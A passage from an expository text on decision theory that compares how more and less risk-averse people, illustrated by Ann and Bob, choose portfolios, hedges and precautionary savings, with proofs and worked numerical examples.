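This is Ann's condition with an extra weight, φ', on each state. When q is positive, wealth is above w and the weight is at most φ'(u_A(w)). When q is negative, the weight is at least φ'(u_A(w)). Replacing every weight by φ'(u_A(w)) therefore cannot lower the expression, and Ann's condition makes the result zero. The original expression is therefore zero or negative, so Bob invests no more than Ann.

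For example, suppose shares return either 20 percentage points more than the safe asset or 10 points less, with equal probability. An investor with exponential utility and a coefficient of absolute risk aversion a does best to put ln 2/(0.3a) dollars in shares. Ann, whose coefficient is 0.001 per dollar, invests about $2,310, and Bob invests half as much because his coefficient is 0.002.

Crawford includes the converse, that if Bob never invests more than Ann, whatever the distribution of returns, then he is weakly more risk averse than she is. Crawford finds it somewhat surprising that certainty equivalents and investments give the same ranking, and warns that this need not hold when initial wealth is uncertain. The result also applies to one person at two levels of wealth, so someone whose Arrow–Pratt coefficient falls as their wealth rises puts more money into shares when they are richer.

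*Risk Aversion and Portfolio Selection in a Continuous-Time Model* (2008) extends the prediction to several risky assets that investors can trade continuously. In this model, everyone holds the safe asset and the same fund of risky assets, which is the portfolio that someone with logarithmic utility would choose. More risk-averse investors put less money into the fund. The choice among many assets thus reduces to a choice between one risky asset and a safe one, to which the weak definition applies.

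### Two risky assets

The argument fails if the alternative to shares is also risky. Suppose Ann and Bob have exponential utility with coefficients of 1 and 2, and each can divide one unit of money between two assets whose returns depend on which of four equally likely states occurs.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First asset | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Second asset | 6 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

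When the first asset pays 4, the second pays 4 plus a fair bet with equal chances of winning or losing 2. When the first pays 2, the second pays 2.2. The second asset has a higher variance, 2.81 against 1, yet Ann puts 32 percent of her money into it and Bob puts in 55 percent. The extra 0.2 arrives when wealth is low, and Bob values money so highly then that he accepts more of the bet to get it.

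In the proof for a safe asset, the weight φ' was high when q was negative and low when q was positive. Here the weight depends mostly on the first asset and is highest in the last two states, where the second asset does slightly better than the first.

Ross applied his stronger ordering to problems of this kind, in which the Arrow–Pratt measures give ambiguous answers. Let y be the payoff of the first asset and y + q the payoff of the second, and suppose that q has a mean of at least zero whatever value y takes. An investor who puts a share s into the second asset has y + sq. Under Ross's condition, u_B = λu_A + G, where G is decreasing and concave. At Ann's best share, the effect of a slightly larger share on Bob's expected utility is

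λ · E[q · u_A'(y + s_A q)] + E[q · G'(y + s_A q)].

The first term is zero by Ann's condition. For any fixed y, because G is concave, G'(y + s_A q) is at most G'(y) when q is positive and at least G'(y) when q is negative, so q · G'(y + s_A q) is never more than q · G'(y). The average of q for that y is at least zero and G'(y) is at most zero, so the average of q · G'(y) is at most zero. This holds for every y, so the second term is zero or negative, and Bob puts no more than Ann into the second asset.

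The difference shows in the example when Ann and Bob have the linex utility x − α · exp(4 − x), with α = 1 for Ann and α = 2 for Bob. They then satisfy Ross's condition for all sums of money. Ann now puts 36 percent into the second asset and Bob 34 percent.

The assumption about q matters as much as the condition on utilities. Hadar and Seo (1990), in *Ross' Measure of Risk Aversion and Portfolio Selection*, show that the prediction may fail if "riskier" only means a mean-preserving spread, or a payoff that is worse by second-order stochastic dominance. Those definitions depend only on each asset's own distribution, not on how the two assets move together. Suppose that, in two equally likely states, one asset pays (5, 2) and another pays (1, 5). Every risk averter who likes money prefers the first if they can hold only one. Ann, who is risk neutral, puts all her money into the first. Bob,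 who has logarithmic utility and is strongly more risk averse than Ann, puts 29 percent of his into the second because it pays well when the first does badly.

For additions to an existing portfolio, *Playing it Safe* (2023) therefore compares how assets combine with the wealth a person already has. It calls one asset a better hedge than another if every strongly risk-averse person prefers it whenever a risk-neutral person does. Checking this only requires comparing total wealth across pairs of states, and the answer does not depend on the states' probabilities. The result extends beyond expected utility, but its benchmark is always a risk-neutral person, and it does not show which of two risk-averse people will buy more of the hedge.

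### Fallback options

Differences in portfolios can also come from differences in circumstances. We saw earlier that a fallback, such as limited liability, always makes an expected-utility maximiser weakly less risk averse. Curello and colleagues also show by how much. When wealth and the fallback are both sums of money, and the relevant functions are smooth, the person behaves as if their Arrow–Pratt coefficient were

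true coefficient − G'(x)/G(x),

where G(x) is the probability that the fallback is worth at most x. Since the person takes whichever is worth more, the gamble's outcome or the fallback, an extra dollar at wealth x is useful only if the fallback is worth no more than x. This multiplies marginal utility by G(x).

Suppose Bob, with a true coefficient of 0.002, gains a fallback for which this ratio is 0.001 at every level of wealth he can reach. He then behaves like someone with a coefficient of 0.001, so in the portfolio problem with a safe asset he puts $2,310 into shares, the same as Ann. An economist who sees only their portfolios cannot tell whether Bob is as tolerant of risk as Ann or has a fallback that she lacks. In general, an economist can infer a lower limit on someone's true risk aversion from their choices among gambles, but no upper limit and essentially nothing about the fallback.

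Improving the fallback makes a person take more risk, whatever the gamble, only if the new fallback passes a test: for every amount, it must remain better when we consider only the cases in which each fallback is worth at most that amount. Raising only the fallback's highest values may fail this test. Curello and colleagues also prove that fallbacks are the only changes of their kind that always reduce risk aversion, which sets them apart from background risks.

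All these results use the weak definition and do not carry over to the strong one. Bob's coefficient is 0.001 with the fallback and 0.002 without it, and as we saw, the strong definition does not rank two people with these coefficients once wealth varies by more than $693.

### Saving for an uncertain future

People who don't know what they will earn next year may save more as a precaution. Economists using different models disagree about whether more risk-averse people save more for this reason. Bommier and colleagues argue that the disagreement comes from how the models measure risk aversion, and they derive a general prediction from their own way of comparing it.

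The comparison again covers only people who rank sure streams of consumption the same way. One plan is riskier than another if its lifetime utility is worse in the bad part of the distribution and better in the good part, with a single crossing between the two. The two plans need not have the same mean. This definition depends only on how people rank sure streams, not on which utility function represents that ranking. Bob is more risk averse than Ann if she accepts every such increase in risk that he accepts.

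Suppose that Ann and Bob know their income this year but not next year's, and choose how much to consume now. They would consume more now if they knew that next year's income would be high, so consuming more now makes them better off if income turns out high and worse off if it turns out low. If Bob consumed more now than Ann, his plan would be a riskier version of hers. He ranks his plan at least as high as hers, so by the definition she would too, which contradicts the assumption that her plan is her only best one. Bob therefore consumes no more than Ann now, and saves at least as much.

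The proof assumes that Ann and Bob respect dominance, which rules out the case where one plan is better throughout. It also assumes that people like to smooth consumption over time and would consume more now if they were richer. It does not assume expected utility.

For example, suppose Ann and Bob both rank sure streams by lifetime utility U = ln c₁ + ln c₂, where c₁ is consumption now and c₂ is consumption next year. Each earns 10 now and either 0 or 10 next year, with equal probability, and savings earn no interest. Ann maximises the expected value of U, while Bob maximises the expected value of −exp(−U), a concave transform of U. Ann saves 3.90 and Bob saves 4.55. If next year's income were a sure 5, both would save 2.50. Precautionary saving, the difference between saving with and without the uncertainty, is therefore 1.40 for Ann and 2.05 for Bob. The theorem implies only that precautionary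 saving is at least as large for the more risk-averse person, not that it is positive.

Under expected utility, Bommier and colleagues' comparison is equivalent to Pratt's condition applied to lifetime utility, so the weak definition is enough for the prediction. It is not enough outside expected utility. The Epstein-Zin model, the most popular alternative for studying saving, has one parameter for the dislike of variation over time and another, γ, for the dislike of risk. It replaces uncertain future consumption with a certainty equivalent that depends on γ, then adds up utility over time. A higher γ always lowers certainty equivalents, so it makes a person weakly more risk averse. But Bommier and colleagues prove that their stronger comparison cannot rank any two people with different values of γ, even if we consider only gambles with two equally likely outcomes.

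Suppose Ann and Bob rank sure streams by √c₁ + √c₂, with γ = 0.5 for Ann and γ = 2 for Bob.

| | Consumption now | Consumption later | Lifetime utility, bad outcome | Lifetime utility, good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 8.97 | 8.1 or 9.9 | 5.84 | 6.14 |
| Second plan | 25 | 0.8 or 1.2 | 5.89 | 6.10 |

Lifetime utility is riskier under the first plan. Bob is indifferent between the two plans, but Ann strictly prefers the second, so she refuses an increase in risk that Bob accepts. The parameter γ measures how much a person dislikes proportional risk in later consumption. That risk is only 10 percent in the first plan but 20 percent in the second. This helps explain why Miles Kimball and Philippe Weil found that precautionary saving does not always rise with γ.

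If income is certain but the return on savings is not, the prediction depends on how people would respond to a higher known return. Some would save more because saving is more rewarding. Extra saving helps them most when the return is good, so a more risk-averse person in this group saves less. Others would save less because they need to put aside less to reach a given level of consumption. Among these people, a more risk-averse person saves more. These predictions also require Bommier and colleagues' comparison, or Pratt's if people maximise expected utility.

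Bommier and colleagues find that greater risk aversion reduces saving when people may also die before they can spend their savings. Dying early is the bad outcome, and saving less makes it less bad because the person has consumed more by then.
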